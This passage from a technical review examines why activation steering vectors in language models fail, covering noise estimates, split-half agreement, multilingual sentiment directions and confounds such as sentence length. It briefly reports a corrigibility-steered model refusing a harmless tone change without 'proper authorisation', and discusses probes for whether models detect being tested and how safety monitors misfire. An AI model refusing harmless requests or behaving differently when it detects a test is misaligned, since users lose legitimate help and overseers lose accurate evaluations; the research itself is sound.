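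Pres and colleagues also asked a model steered toward corrigibility to authorise a change to a more formal tone. It agreed when the question offered two answers to choose from, but when the question was open-ended it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. Panickssery and colleagues had published a reply to the same open-ended question in which the steered model authorised the change. Single replies are weak evidence either way. In another of Pres and colleagues' examples, with the myopia vector applied, "latter" (the patient choice) and "immediate" each had a 0.39 probability of being the next word, so chance would decide which answer a reader saw.

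Later benchmarks have compared steering with prompting. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, evaluated 23 methods, including the plain mean difference, on two Gemma 2 models. No activation-steering method made the models express the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also causing more side effects, such as less fluent or less relevant text. Steering can still add to a prompt's effect. Panickssery and colleagues had found that, in the 13B model, adding a vector strengthened five of the seven behaviours beyond what a system prompt achieved alone. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tested each method at a single fixed strength, as a deployed system might use it, and reported that many apparent gains were brittle when conditions changed.

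### Replication across 36 models

The widest test across models concerns other kinds of steering. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. None of the three uses an ordinary mean-difference vector:

- **DoLa** adds no vector. It compares the next-token probabilities at the model's last layer with those implied by an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen.
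- **A function vector** is a sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions. The averages come from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word.
- **A task vector** is the activation at one layer after a prompt containing examples of a task. It replaces the activation in a new prompt instead of being added to it.

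The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, left it at 29% in Llama 2 7B, and lowered it from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. Part of the original gain came from a scoring method that could favour longer answers.

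For the other two methods, Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including translation and naming capital cities. They compared a model's accuracy when it had the vector but no examples with its accuracy when it had five examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of combinations of model and task in which the vector recovered at least a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
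|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures depend on using the best settings for each model and task. With the default settings, function vectors would have come close to the five-example accuracy in only a fifth of cases.

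These failures show that a steering method that works in one or two models may not work in the next. They are not evidence about noise in activation differences, because none of the three methods averages differences over contrast pairs. DoLa does subtract, but it subtracts one layer's output from another's for the same text. The failures are also consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that the same datasets are easiest to steer across models. The order of difficulty can be the same in two models even if steering works well in one and hardly at all in the other.

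## Whether scattered contrasts explain the steering failures

In Llama 2 7B Chat, steering pushes about a third of inputs the wrong way, and the share varies widely between datasets. Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the contrast pairs. For each of the 36 datasets, they built a vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Braun extended the analysis in a thesis posted in February 2026.

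A suspected cause of steering failures is that a dataset's activation differences point in many directions. This scatter may be noise from the topics and wording of the questions, which more pairs would average away. Or the behaviour may not correspond to one direction, in which case more pairs would only give a more precise average of differences that have no common direction.

### Directional agreement and separation

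*Directional agreement* is the average cosine similarity between a dataset's activation differences and the vector built from them. It is 1 if every difference points the same way. With 250 pairs of pure noise, it would still be about 0.06, because each difference contributes to the vector it is compared with.

Average agreement was 0.48 in the six most steerable datasets and 0.19 in the six least steerable. Across all 36 datasets, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average steering effect and −0.78 with the share of anti-steerable inputs.

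The first correlation partly results from how the vector is computed and applied. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the vector shorter. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, although the differences had broadly similar lengths across datasets. Steering adds the vector without normalizing its length, so the same multiplier has a weaker effect in a scattered dataset. But a shorter vector should not reverse the effect, so the correlation with anti-steerable inputs is the better evidence.

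The second measure, the discriminability index d′, describes how well the vector separates positive texts from negative ones. Project every activation onto the vector, then divide the gap between the two group averages by the typical spread within a group:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((variance⁺ + variance⁻)/2).

The average negative text scores −1 and the average positive text scores +1, so a d′ of 2 means each group has a standard deviation of 1. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, about 16% of negative texts then score above the midpoint, compared with about 0.1% when d′ is 6. The two groups formed separate clusters in the dataset about accepting a neutral change of goal, but overlapped heavily in a dataset about average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing.

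Datasets with a higher d′ were also easier to steer and had fewer anti-steerable inputs. Directional agreement and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.71, but they can disagree because d′ ignores which texts are paired. Suppose the questions in a dataset differ greatly in their scores, but each positive text scores exactly one point above its partner and differs from it in no other way. Directional agreement would be perfect, but d′ could be low.

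Braun also tried directions from two standard classifiers, and the groups hardly overlapped along these, even in the least steerable datasets. This is weak evidence of a better direction, because Braun measured the overlap on the same activations used to train the classifiers, and a classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever the points represent.

### Whether 150 pairs are enough

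Braun compared vectors built from subsets of the pairs with the 500-pair reference vector. In most datasets, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets.

These cosines are too flattering, because the reference included the subsets' own pairs, but the noise formulas can correct for that. For a dataset that just reaches 0.95 with 150 pairs, the steps are:

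1. Set the expected cosine between a subset and the full set equal to the reported value: √((1 + s/500)/(1 + s/150)) = 0.95.
2. Square both sides and multiply out: 1 + 0.0020s = 0.9025 + 0.0060s.
3. Solve for the noise ratio: s = 0.0975/0.0040, or about 24.
4. Find the cosine between the 150-pair vector and its limiting direction: 1/√(1 + 24/150), or about 0.93.
5. Find the cosine between two vectors built from separate sets of 150 pairs: 1/(1 + 24/150), or about 0.86.

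Whether 150 pairs are enough therefore depends on the purpose. The vector is close to its limit, but a second vector built from 150 new pairs would point about 30 degrees away from it. For this dataset, reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the limit would take about 225 pairs, and reaching 0.95 between two independent vectors would take about 460 pairs each.

These results are hard to reconcile with the cosines above 0.99 that Braun and colleagues report between vectors built from 200 to 500 pairs. With s = 24, two random samples of 200 pairs from a pool of 500 would have an expected cosine of about 0.94, or about 0.89 if the samples shared no pairs. The reported cosines may apply only to the more consistent datasets or prompt formats.

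#### How much noise the vectors contained

Directional agreement gives another estimate of s. A single activation difference is a subset of one pair, so its expected cosine with the 250-pair vector is √((1 + s/250)/(1 + s)). Solving for s in each group of six datasets gives:

| Datasets, from most to least steerable | Directional agreement | Implied s | Implied cosine of the 250-pair vector with its limit |
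|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.48 | 3.4 | 0.99 |
| 7–12 | 0.42 | 4.8 | 0.99 |
| 13–18 | 0.34 | 7.9 | 0.98 |
| 19–24 | 0.29 | 11 | 0.98 |
| 25–30 | 0.26 | 15 | 0.97 |
| 31–36 | 0.19 | 30 | 0.94 |

These figures are rough because they come from group averages and assume independent pairs. But they fit the subset results, in which most datasets passed 0.95 with 150 pairs. They also fit the lengths of the differences, which imply an s of about 3 in the most steerable datasets and more than 15 in the least steerable.

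The last row is evidence against the noise explanation. In the least steerable datasets, steering moved about 48% of inputs the wrong way, yet the vectors were probably within 20 degrees of their limits. Similar questions could make the 250 pairs equivalent to fewer independent ones, but even if they were equivalent to only 100, the cosine between a vector and its limit would be 0.88.

Noise of this size could still matter if the model were very sensitive to it. The vector is the true mean difference plus noise about a third as long. To cause the steering failures, the noise would have to reverse the effect of the true difference on nearly half the inputs.

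### Different formats and different directions

Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt formats built from three ingredients: an answer letter at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. In formats without the answer letter, the positive and negative prompts differed only in the instruction or the examples. The test questions had the same format throughout. The effects below are changes in the logit difference with a multiplier of 1, averaged over all 36 datasets.

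| Answer letter | Instruction | Worked examples | Average effect | Anti-steerable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 1.30 | 33% |
| No | Yes | No | 0.91 | 29% |
| No | No | Yes | 0.79 | 35% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1.05 | 37% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.63 | 43% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.58 | 43% |

The largest average is more than twice the smallest, but the differences are small compared with the variation between inputs, and no format was best on every dataset. (A chart in their appendix gives slightly different averages, from 0.68 to 1.52.)

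Sampling noise cannot explain cosines as low as 0.07 between the formats' vectors. Even with s = 24, two vectors built from independent sets of 250 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.91 if they converged to the same limit, so the formats' vectors must converge to different directions.

The formats also provide a rough test of the noise explanation. Braun found that in the format with an instruction and no answer letter, vectors from only ten pairs had cosines above 0.95 in most datasets. The same calculation as before gives an s of about 1.1 or less for these datasets, roughly a twentieth of the value for a dataset that needs 150 pairs to reach 0.95. A vector from 250 such pairs would be almost identical to its limit. Yet 29% of inputs were anti-steerable in this format, compared with 33% in the standard one.

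This comparison is confounded because changing the format changed both the noise and the limiting direction. The instruction pairs may agree so well partly because they repeat the same instructions, in which case the vector would precisely measure the wording. Still, the comparison shows that directional agreement alone does not make steering reliable. Agreement predicts which datasets are easy to steer within the standard format, but not which format will steer best.

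*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found something similar when steering models to be more faithful in their written reasoning. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector built from one set of questions aligned with none of the vectors from other sets, but it still changed behaviour on one of those sets. It came from a much earlier layer than the others, which may explain the lack of alignment. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other but did not change behaviour.

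### Separation and steerability in six models

Braun's results come from one model. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested whether they hold more widely, using six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their 38 datasets covered personality and beliefs (26), truthfulness (5) and safety (7). They built a vector at every layer from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half using Tan and colleagues' method.

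Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations).

Across all models, datasets and layers, this ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. In individual models the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Directional agreement correlated with steerability about as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82.

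Some layers and datasets are easier to steer than others, and either difference alone could produce a correlation between the ratio and steerability. To control for layer, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each layer's average from both, then correlated what was left. They did the same for datasets. The correlation was 0.74 in both cases, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56 when they controlled for dataset.

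With layer held fixed, the correlation shows that datasets with a higher ratio are easier to steer, as in Braun's results. Holding the dataset fixed instead shows that a vector works better at layers where the ratio is higher, so the ratio can help in choosing a layer. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that d′ identified the best layer for steering Gemma 2 9B on five datasets. Where d′ was high, the position of a generated token's activation along the vector also helped predict whether steering had worked on that example.

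Vector length accounts for some of the correlation, as it probably does in Braun's data. For the personality and belief datasets, squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models. The full ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65 in those two models, so dividing by the variance adds information, at least in Llama.

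Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), found a correlation of −0.045 between steering performance and the separation of positive and negative examples across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. This seems to contradict the findings above, but their measure did not divide the separation by the spread within each group. They also judged performance by how strongly the steered answers showed the trait rather than by how much steering had changed them, so a trait that the model already showed could score well. Their result is a reason not to rely on raw separation, and it fits the weak correlations for length alone in Llama.

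#### What the ratio leaves out

Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio ignores the covariance between the two texts in a pair, so it does not measure how noisy a vector is. In the earlier example of matched pairs, the true mean difference had a squared length of 4 and the two sides had a combined variance of 200. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 4/200 = 0.02, which seems to imply a noise ratio of 50, but the actual noise ratio was 5 because most of the variance cancelled within pairs. The unmatched texts in that example would have the same signal-to-noise ratio but ten times the noise.

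If noise in the vector were the main reason for poor steering, a measure that takes account of the pairing should predict steerability better than one that doesn't. Directional agreement takes account of the pairing, but its rank correlations with steerability were only slightly higher than the ratio's, and its ordinary correlations were mostly lower. This comparison doesn't favour the noise explanation, but the two measures are too similar for the result to be strong evidence against it.

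#### The synthetic test

Nobody knows the true direction of a behaviour in a real model, so Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial activations where they knew it. Each activation was the sum of one target feature and 20 to 120 background features chosen at random. The target feature was stronger on average in the positive examples. They built a mean-difference vector from 400 pairs, measured its cosine with the target direction, and repeated this 6,000 times with different settings.

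The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that cosine, but only −0.33 with the number of active background features and almost none with how much the features overlapped. Bhattarai and Alhanai take this as evidence that the ratio predicts steerability because it tracks how well the vector recovers the true direction.

The noise formula predicts this result. The two sides of each artificial pair were independent apart from the features they drew on, so there was little covariance to ignore, and the signal-to-noise ratio was close to 1/s. With the number of pairs fixed at 400, the expected cosine, 1/√(1 + s/400), depends only on s, so a strong rank correlation was almost guaranteed.

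The test also assumes that a behaviour has a single true direction, which is the point in dispute. Every artificial dataset had exactly one, so only noise could make a vector miss it. The datasets were also far noisier than Braun's data. Even with the fewest background features and the largest gap between positive and negative examples, the settings imply an s above 100. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether real behaviours have a single direction, and Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that their correlations do not establish a cause.

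### Noise or more than one direction

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when a behaviour lacks a coherent direction. Their correlations are compatible with that, but low directional agreement can arise in other ways. Consider two invented datasets:

- **One direction with noise.** Every difference is the same true mean plus random noise spread over thousands of dimensions, with s = 1.5.
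- **Two directions.** Three quarters of the differences equal a vector *a* and the rest equal a vector *b*. Both have length 1, and their cosine with each other is −0.6.

Directional agreement is about 0.63 in both datasets, and with 250 pairs both vectors are very close to their limits. In the second dataset, though, the limit is 0.75*a* + 0.25*b*. Its dot product is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.6 with *a* and −0.45 + 0.25 = −0.2 with *b*. If each input responds to its own group's direction, steering works on three quarters of inputs and backfires on the rest, and adding more pairs would not change this.

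A researcher could tell these datasets apart by looking at the cosines between individual differences. In the first, nearly every pair of differences would have a cosine of about 0.4. In the second, a pair would have a cosine of 1 if both differences came from the same group and −0.6 if they did not. The average cosine is 0.4 in both datasets, so the researcher would need to look at the whole distribution. Groups in real data would be harder to see because each would contain noise.

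Steering experiments could test the explanations more directly:

| Experiment | If noise is the cause | If there are several directions |
|---|---|---|
| Build vectors from more and more pairs | The share of anti-steerable inputs keeps falling | The share levels off |
| Rebuild the vector from new pairs of the same kind | Different inputs fail each time | Mostly the same inputs fail |
| Build a separate vector for each group of similar differences | Little improvement beyond that from a single precise vector | Each vector works on its own group, including inputs that failed before |

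Braun's steering tests all used 250 pairs, so they do not show how the failures change with sample size. Bas and Novak's vectors for a vegan persona improved with more examples, so noise is a problem for small samples. With s = 30, a vector from 20 pairs would have a cosine of only 0.63 with the vector it would approach as more pairs were added.

At 250 pairs, the evidence favours the second explanation. The vectors were already close to the directions they would converge to with more pairs, and the instruction pairs left nearly as many failures despite being much more consistent. Braun also compared the seven formats input by input. Datasets that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy with the others, but correlations across individual inputs were mixed, and some were negative. Which inputs fail therefore depends partly on the vector, not just on the question. Since noise was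 small, the most likely reason is that the formats converge to different directions, which suit different inputs.

A single vector could fail to steer a behaviour for more than one reason. The behaviour might have several directions, or it might have one direction that later layers use differently depending on the question, as the biases toward particular answer letters suggest. Separate vectors for groups of similar differences would help if there were several directions. They might not help if there were only one, because the differences could all point the same way even if steering affected some questions differently from others.

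## Sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Braun's vectors were close to their limiting directions because each came from 250 pairs. A vector from fewer or less consistent pairs can be mostly noise, and a researcher who checks only how well the model's activations separate two kinds of text may not notice. Said and colleagues measured both the noise in the vectors and the separation on the same data in September 2026.

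In each of three languages, native speakers wrote 100 contrast pairs, four on each of 25 topics. One message in a pair is pleased and the other is annoyed about the same thing. The Hausa and Yoruba writers did not see the English messages. Said and colleagues ran the messages through four models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and AfroLlama V1, from the organisation Jacaranda Health. For each model and language they took these steps:

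1. Record the activation at the last token of each message, at every layer.
2. Use ten topics to choose the layer with the highest split-half agreement, leaving out layers where the sentiment direction resembled a direction for sentence length.
3. Measure agreement on the other fifteen topics, split into groups of seven and eight, or about 30 pairs each.
4. Train a linear classifier on the 40 pairs from the first ten topics, at the same layer, and test it on the 120 messages from the other fifteen.

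The last column below uses the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate, from the agreement, how close a vector built from all 60 evaluation pairs is to its limit.

| Model | Language | Split-half agreement | Classifier accuracy | Implied cosine with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | English | 0.852 | 0.983 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Hausa | 0.703 | 0.767 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Yoruba | 0.101 | 0.625 | 0.43 |
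| Gemma 4 E4B | English | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Hausa | 0.762 | 0.808 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Yoruba | 0.399 | 0.683 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 12B | English | 0.804 | 0.992 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Hausa | 0.598 | 0.808 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Yoruba | 0.185 | 0.625 | 0.56 |
| AfroLlama | English | 0.737 | 0.967 | 0.92 |
| AfroLlama | Hausa | 0.589 | 0.867 | 0.86 |
| AfroLlama | Yoruba | 0.329 | 0.742 | 0.70 |

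In every model, both agreement and accuracy were highest in English and lowest in Yoruba. Within a language, models could rank differently on the two measures. In Hausa, AfroLlama had the lowest agreement but the highest accuracy.

Said and colleagues repeated the analysis with twenty different divisions of the topics into groups of ten and fifteen. The languages ranked in the same order of agreement in all 77 comparisons where every language had a usable layer. The divisions reuse the same messages, so new messages might give a different order. Individual values varied considerably. For Gemma 4 E2B in Yoruba, agreement ranged from −0.117 to 0.275, and the procedure selected twelve different layers across eighteen divisions.

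The order of the languages also matches their *tokenizer fertility*, the average number of tokens per word, which was about 1.1 in English, 1.8 to 2.0 in Hausa and 2.6 to 2.9 in Yoruba. Splitting words into more pieces might make a direction harder to estimate, but three languages give only three data points, however many models are tested. The languages also differ in grammar and in how much of each was in the models' training data, so Said and colleagues make no causal claim. Another concept might not give the same order.

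### How many pairs Yoruba would need

The lowest agreement, 0.101, is the cosine between two vectors built from about 30 pairs each. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a squared cosine of 2 × 0.101/1.101, or 0.18, between the vector from all 60 pairs and the vector that an unlimited number of pairs would give. The cosine is therefore about 0.43, which is an angle of 65 degrees. Noise makes up more than four fifths of the 60-pair vector's squared length.

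The noise formulas also give a rough idea of how much more text would help:

1. Agreement is 1/(1 + s/n), so with n = 30 the noise ratio s is 30 × 0.899/0.101, or about 267.
2. For two separate vectors to agree at 0.9, each needs 9s pairs, or about 2,400.
3. For a single vector to have a cosine of 0.9 with its limit, it needs about 1,140.

By the same calculation, Gemma 4 E4B in English would need only about 40 pairs per vector for an agreement of 0.9.

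The Yoruba figure is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the agreement runs from −0.100 to 0.302. About 620 pairs per vector would be enough at the upper end, but no number would be enough at the lower end, where there is no sign of a common direction.

### Whether to count pairs, topics or authors

The estimate of 2,400 pairs assumes that the new pairs would resemble the old ones, with four on each topic, and so would cover about 600 topics. Writing 320 pairs on each of the original seven or eight topics would probably help much less, because pairs on the same topic tend to share noise.

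*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem in tests of language models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of the questions about it wrong. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error of one model's score about three times as large, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions. If the answers within a group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation.

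If Yoruba pairs on the same topic shared all their noise, 600 pairs, one on each of 600 topics, would do as well as 2,400 pairs on those topics. If they shared none, the topics wouldn't matter, and matching 2,400 pairs would take 2,400 pairs. Said and colleagues do not report how much of the noise came from topics.

Sample size may need to be counted in prompt wordings rather than topics. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions meant to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. Noël placed the same task texts inside prompts that announced an evaluation and prompts that suggested ordinary use, with six wordings of each. Vectors from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 when the wordings stayed the same, but the cosine fell to 0.37 when the wordings changed. A researcher who tested only new tasks would have thought the direction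 almost perfectly reliable, however many tasks they added.

A reliability test should vary whatever the researcher wants the direction to generalise across, such as topics or authors. In Said and colleagues' data, three people wrote the messages in each language, each on different topics. A random split will usually put topics by the same author in both halves, so the agreement between halves mainly estimates the agreement to expect with new topics from the same three people. Agreement might be lower still with new authors. Said and colleagues could not check this because their records of who wrote what were incomplete.

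### Why a classifier can work when the direction does not repeat

In the case with the lowest agreement, the classifier got 75 of 120 messages right (an accuracy of 0.625), when guessing would get about 60. That is better than chance but poor, so better evidence that accuracy and agreement differ comes from a variant in which Said and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a message (*mean pooling*). For AfroLlama in English, the classifier was then right 92% of the time, although the agreement between the mean-difference vectors from the two halves was only 0.463.

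One reason, as with the vectors built from eight stories, is that a vector can classify well even if only part of it points the right way. Suppose that scores have the same spread in every direction and that pleased and annoyed messages are 4 standard deviations apart along the limiting direction. A cut-off halfway between the groups would classify about 98% of messages correctly. Along a vector with a cosine of 0.43 with the limiting direction, the groups would be 4 × 0.43 = 1.7 standard deviations apart, and a halfway cut-off would still classify about 80% correctly. But two vectors like this, built from separate pairs, would have a cosine of only 0.18 with each other.

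A trained classifier can be even less stable. Said and colleagues trained classifiers on each half of the evaluation topics and compared their weights, which also form a direction. In the English results for Gemma 4 E2B, the classifier weights agreed at 0.516, compared with 0.858 for mean differences. With mean pooling, the figures were 0.182 and 0.724, even though a classifier at that layer had been right 94% of the time. Mean differences agreed better in all 23 combinations of model, language and method that had a usable layer. The comparison somewhat favours mean differences, because Said and colleagues chose the layers where those differences agreed best.

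Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this can happen in linear regression. Take directions in activation space that are uncorrelated with one another. The weight that regression gives to one of them is

weight = covariance with the label / (variance along the direction + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has a small chance covariance with the label, proportional to the standard deviation along that direction. With no penalty, the formula divides this by the variance, so the chance weight is proportional to 1 over the standard deviation. If activations vary a hundredth as much along one irrelevant direction as along another, the first typically gets a hundred times the weight.

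These large weights have little effect on the scores, because they multiply numbers that hardly vary. Suppose one classifier has weights of (1, 10, 0) and another has (1, 0, 10), and activations have a standard deviation of 1 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the other two. Both scores are nearly equal to the first number in the activation, so the classifiers agree about almost every text, even though their weights have a cosine of only 0.01. They would disagree more often on texts that varied more in the second and third dimensions, which is a risk for a monitor trained on one kind of text and used on another.

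As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances. With equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the covariances point in the direction of the mean difference. This would explain why mean differences repeat better, although Emneby and colleagues did not study logistic regression with a fixed penalty, the type of classifier that Said and colleagues used.

### A repeatable direction for sentence length

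The Yoruba direction that repeated well but mostly measured sentence length came from layer 2 of AfroLlama, with mean pooling. Its agreement of 0.943 was calculated on the ten topics used to choose a layer. To build the length direction, Said and colleagues averaged the two activations in each pair, then took the difference between pairs with more words than the median and pairs with fewer. The absolute cosine between the length and sentiment directions was 0.997.

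For the halves to agree so well, one kind of message was probably longer on balance in most topics. Mean pooling may have magnified the difference. Gomez, Taibi and Kooistra (2025) left special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, out of their averages in *TOPol* because these tokens have unusually large activations. Said and colleagues kept them in. If a special token has a value of 1,000 in some dimension and ordinary tokens have values near zero, the average is 100 for a message of ten tokens and 50 for a message of twenty. That dimension would then measure the message's length, regardless of its content. Nobody has tested whether this happened in AfroLlama.

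Choosing the layer with the highest agreement makes such mistakes more likely, because a consistent difference in length can be easier to detect than a difference in mood. Said and colleagues therefore excluded any layer where the two directions had a cosine of 0.15 or more. With mean pooling, no layer passed for AfroLlama on the Yoruba texts, so they reported no result for that combination. Raising the limit to 0.20 would have admitted a layer with an agreement of 0.385. Varying the limit between 0.10 and 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any layer was usable, in eight of the 24 combinations of model, language and method.

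The check can also miss a real overlap, because the length direction is estimated from a few dozen pairs. If noise reduced the cosine between this estimate and the direction that unlimited pairs would give to 0.5, a true overlap of 0.28 would appear as 0.14 and pass the check, even if the sentiment direction contained no noise.

### Comparing native and translated texts

Researchers often translate English contrast pairs instead of writing new ones. Said and colleagues tested whether translated pairs give the same direction as native Hausa and Yoruba texts. The median cosine with the native vector was 0.338 for human translations of the English pairs, 0.398 for machine translations of them, and 0.756 for native texts machine-translated into English and back.

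Noise alone would lower these cosines, and Spearman's *correction for attenuation* is a way to allow for it. If the noise in the two vectors is independent, then

observed cosine = cosine between the two limits × c₁ × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors' cosines with their own limits, which the Spearman-Brown formula estimates from split halves. The product c₁ × c₂ is the cosine to expect if the limits are identical. Said and colleagues compared it with the observed cosine. Dividing the observed cosine by it gives an estimate of the cosine between the limits:

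| Texts compared with native ones | Observed cosine | Expected if the limits are identical | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, machine translation, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.576 | 0.819 | 0.70 |
| Yoruba, machine translation, Gemma 4 E2B | 0.296 | 0.258 | 1.15 |
| Hausa, into English and back, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.926 | 0.856 | 1.08 |

No cosine can exceed 1, so something is wrong in the last two rows. Sampling error could fully explain the Yoruba row, as it did the impossible values in Rouder and colleagues' simulation. The reliabilities in the formula are estimates, and Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, shows that treating them as exact can make the confidence interval much too narrow. Said and colleagues avoided this by recalculating the expected cosine with each topic left out in turn. In the Yoruba row, the interval for the expected cosine ran from 0 to 0.534,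 which is too wide to be of much use.

Sampling error is a less convincing explanation for the texts translated into English and back, because the observed cosine exceeded the expected one in all fifteen comparisons. These texts have the same topics and nearly the same content as the originals, so an accident of wording in a native message probably survives in its translation. The two vectors then share noise, which violates an assumption of the correction.

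*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. Suppose two measures each have a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, so their reliability is 0.5, and their true scores correlate at 0.5. If the errors are independent, the observed correlation is 0.5/2 = 0.25, and dividing by the reliability recovers the true correlation of 0.5. If half of the error variance is shared, the covariance rises from 0.5 to 1 and the observed correlation rises to 0.5. Dividing by the reliability then gives 1, as if the two measures were identical.

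The human and machine translations also share topics with the native texts, which may raise their cosines. But shared noise of this kind cannot explain a lower-than-expected cosine. For machine translations, the observed cosine was below the expected one in fourteen of fifteen comparisons, and the 95% interval for the shortfall excluded zero in seven of those fourteen. Machine-translated pairs therefore probably converge to a somewhat different direction from native pairs. The evidence for human translations is weaker, because none of the available intervals excluded zero.

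The vectors from the translated pairs may differ from the native ones because of content rather than translation. The translated pairs began as English messages by other authors, so their content differs too. The texts translated into English and back were machine-translated twice but kept their original content, and their vectors stayed closest to the native ones.

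## Unwanted components that contrast pairs share

Sentence length, which made a Yoruba direction look highly repeatable, is one unwanted component. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists others that often differ between positive and negative prompts along with the intended concept, including sentence structure, answer format and task framing. How such a difference affects a concept vector depends on whether it has the same sign in every pair.

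### Components with the same sign in every pair

Write the activation difference of pair i as

xᵢ = c + u + eᵢ,

where c is the difference due to the concept itself, u is an unwanted difference that is the same in every pair, and eᵢ is noise that averages to zero. Adding pairs removes the noise but leaves c + u. If c and u are at right angles, the cosine between the limiting direction and the concept is

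‖c‖/√(‖c‖² + ‖u‖²).

When u is as long as c, this is 1/√2, or 0.71, no matter how many pairs the researcher collects. It rises to 0.89 if u is half as long as c and falls to 0.45 if u is twice as long.

Split-half agreement still approaches 1. In fact, it rises faster than it would without u, because u makes the true mean difference longer and so lowers the noise ratio. Suppose c has a length of 1 and the noise has a total variance of 50. The noise ratio is 50 without u, and 25 with a u of length 1:

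| Pairs per vector | Agreement between two vectors, without u | Cosine with the concept, without u | Agreement between two vectors, with u | Cosine with the concept, with u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 250 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

A researcher who chose between these two sets of pairs by their agreement would choose the worse one.

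The way researchers select texts can introduce an unwanted component. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) discusses vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures at judging whether one statement follows from another (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). If most failures come from one kind of question, the vector will mainly represent the difference between entailment and contradiction.

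Monitors can have the same problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined classifiers meant to show whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. In the standard training data, tests and ordinary requests also differed in format. When ordinary requests were in a benchmark format, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Training on data in which format varied independently of whether a request was a test reduced this to 7.2%.

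### Components with balanced signs

If an unwanted difference w is positive in half the pairs and negative in the other half, then

xᵢ = c + qᵢw + eᵢ,

where qᵢ is +1 or −1. The w terms cancel exactly in the average, but they scatter the individual differences. Suppose that w is three times as long as c and at right angles to it, and that there is no other noise. Each difference then has a cosine of only 0.32 with the concept, and two differences with opposite signs have a cosine of −0.8. Directional agreement is also 0.32, similar to its value in the middle of Braun's 36 datasets, yet the average points exactly along c.

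The unwanted component w cancels completely only if it has one sign in half the pairs and the opposite sign in the other half. With 60 pairs of one sign and 40 of the other, a fifth of w remains in the average, and the vector's cosine with the concept falls to 0.86.

A random split can make a balanced set look worse than it is. If one half gets more of the positive signs, the other gets more of the negative ones, so the unwanted components left in the two halves point in opposite directions. With 100 balanced pairs, the two halves in this example would agree at only about 0.83, although the vector from all 100 is exact. Putting equal numbers of each sign in both halves avoids the problem.

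#### The yes/no axis

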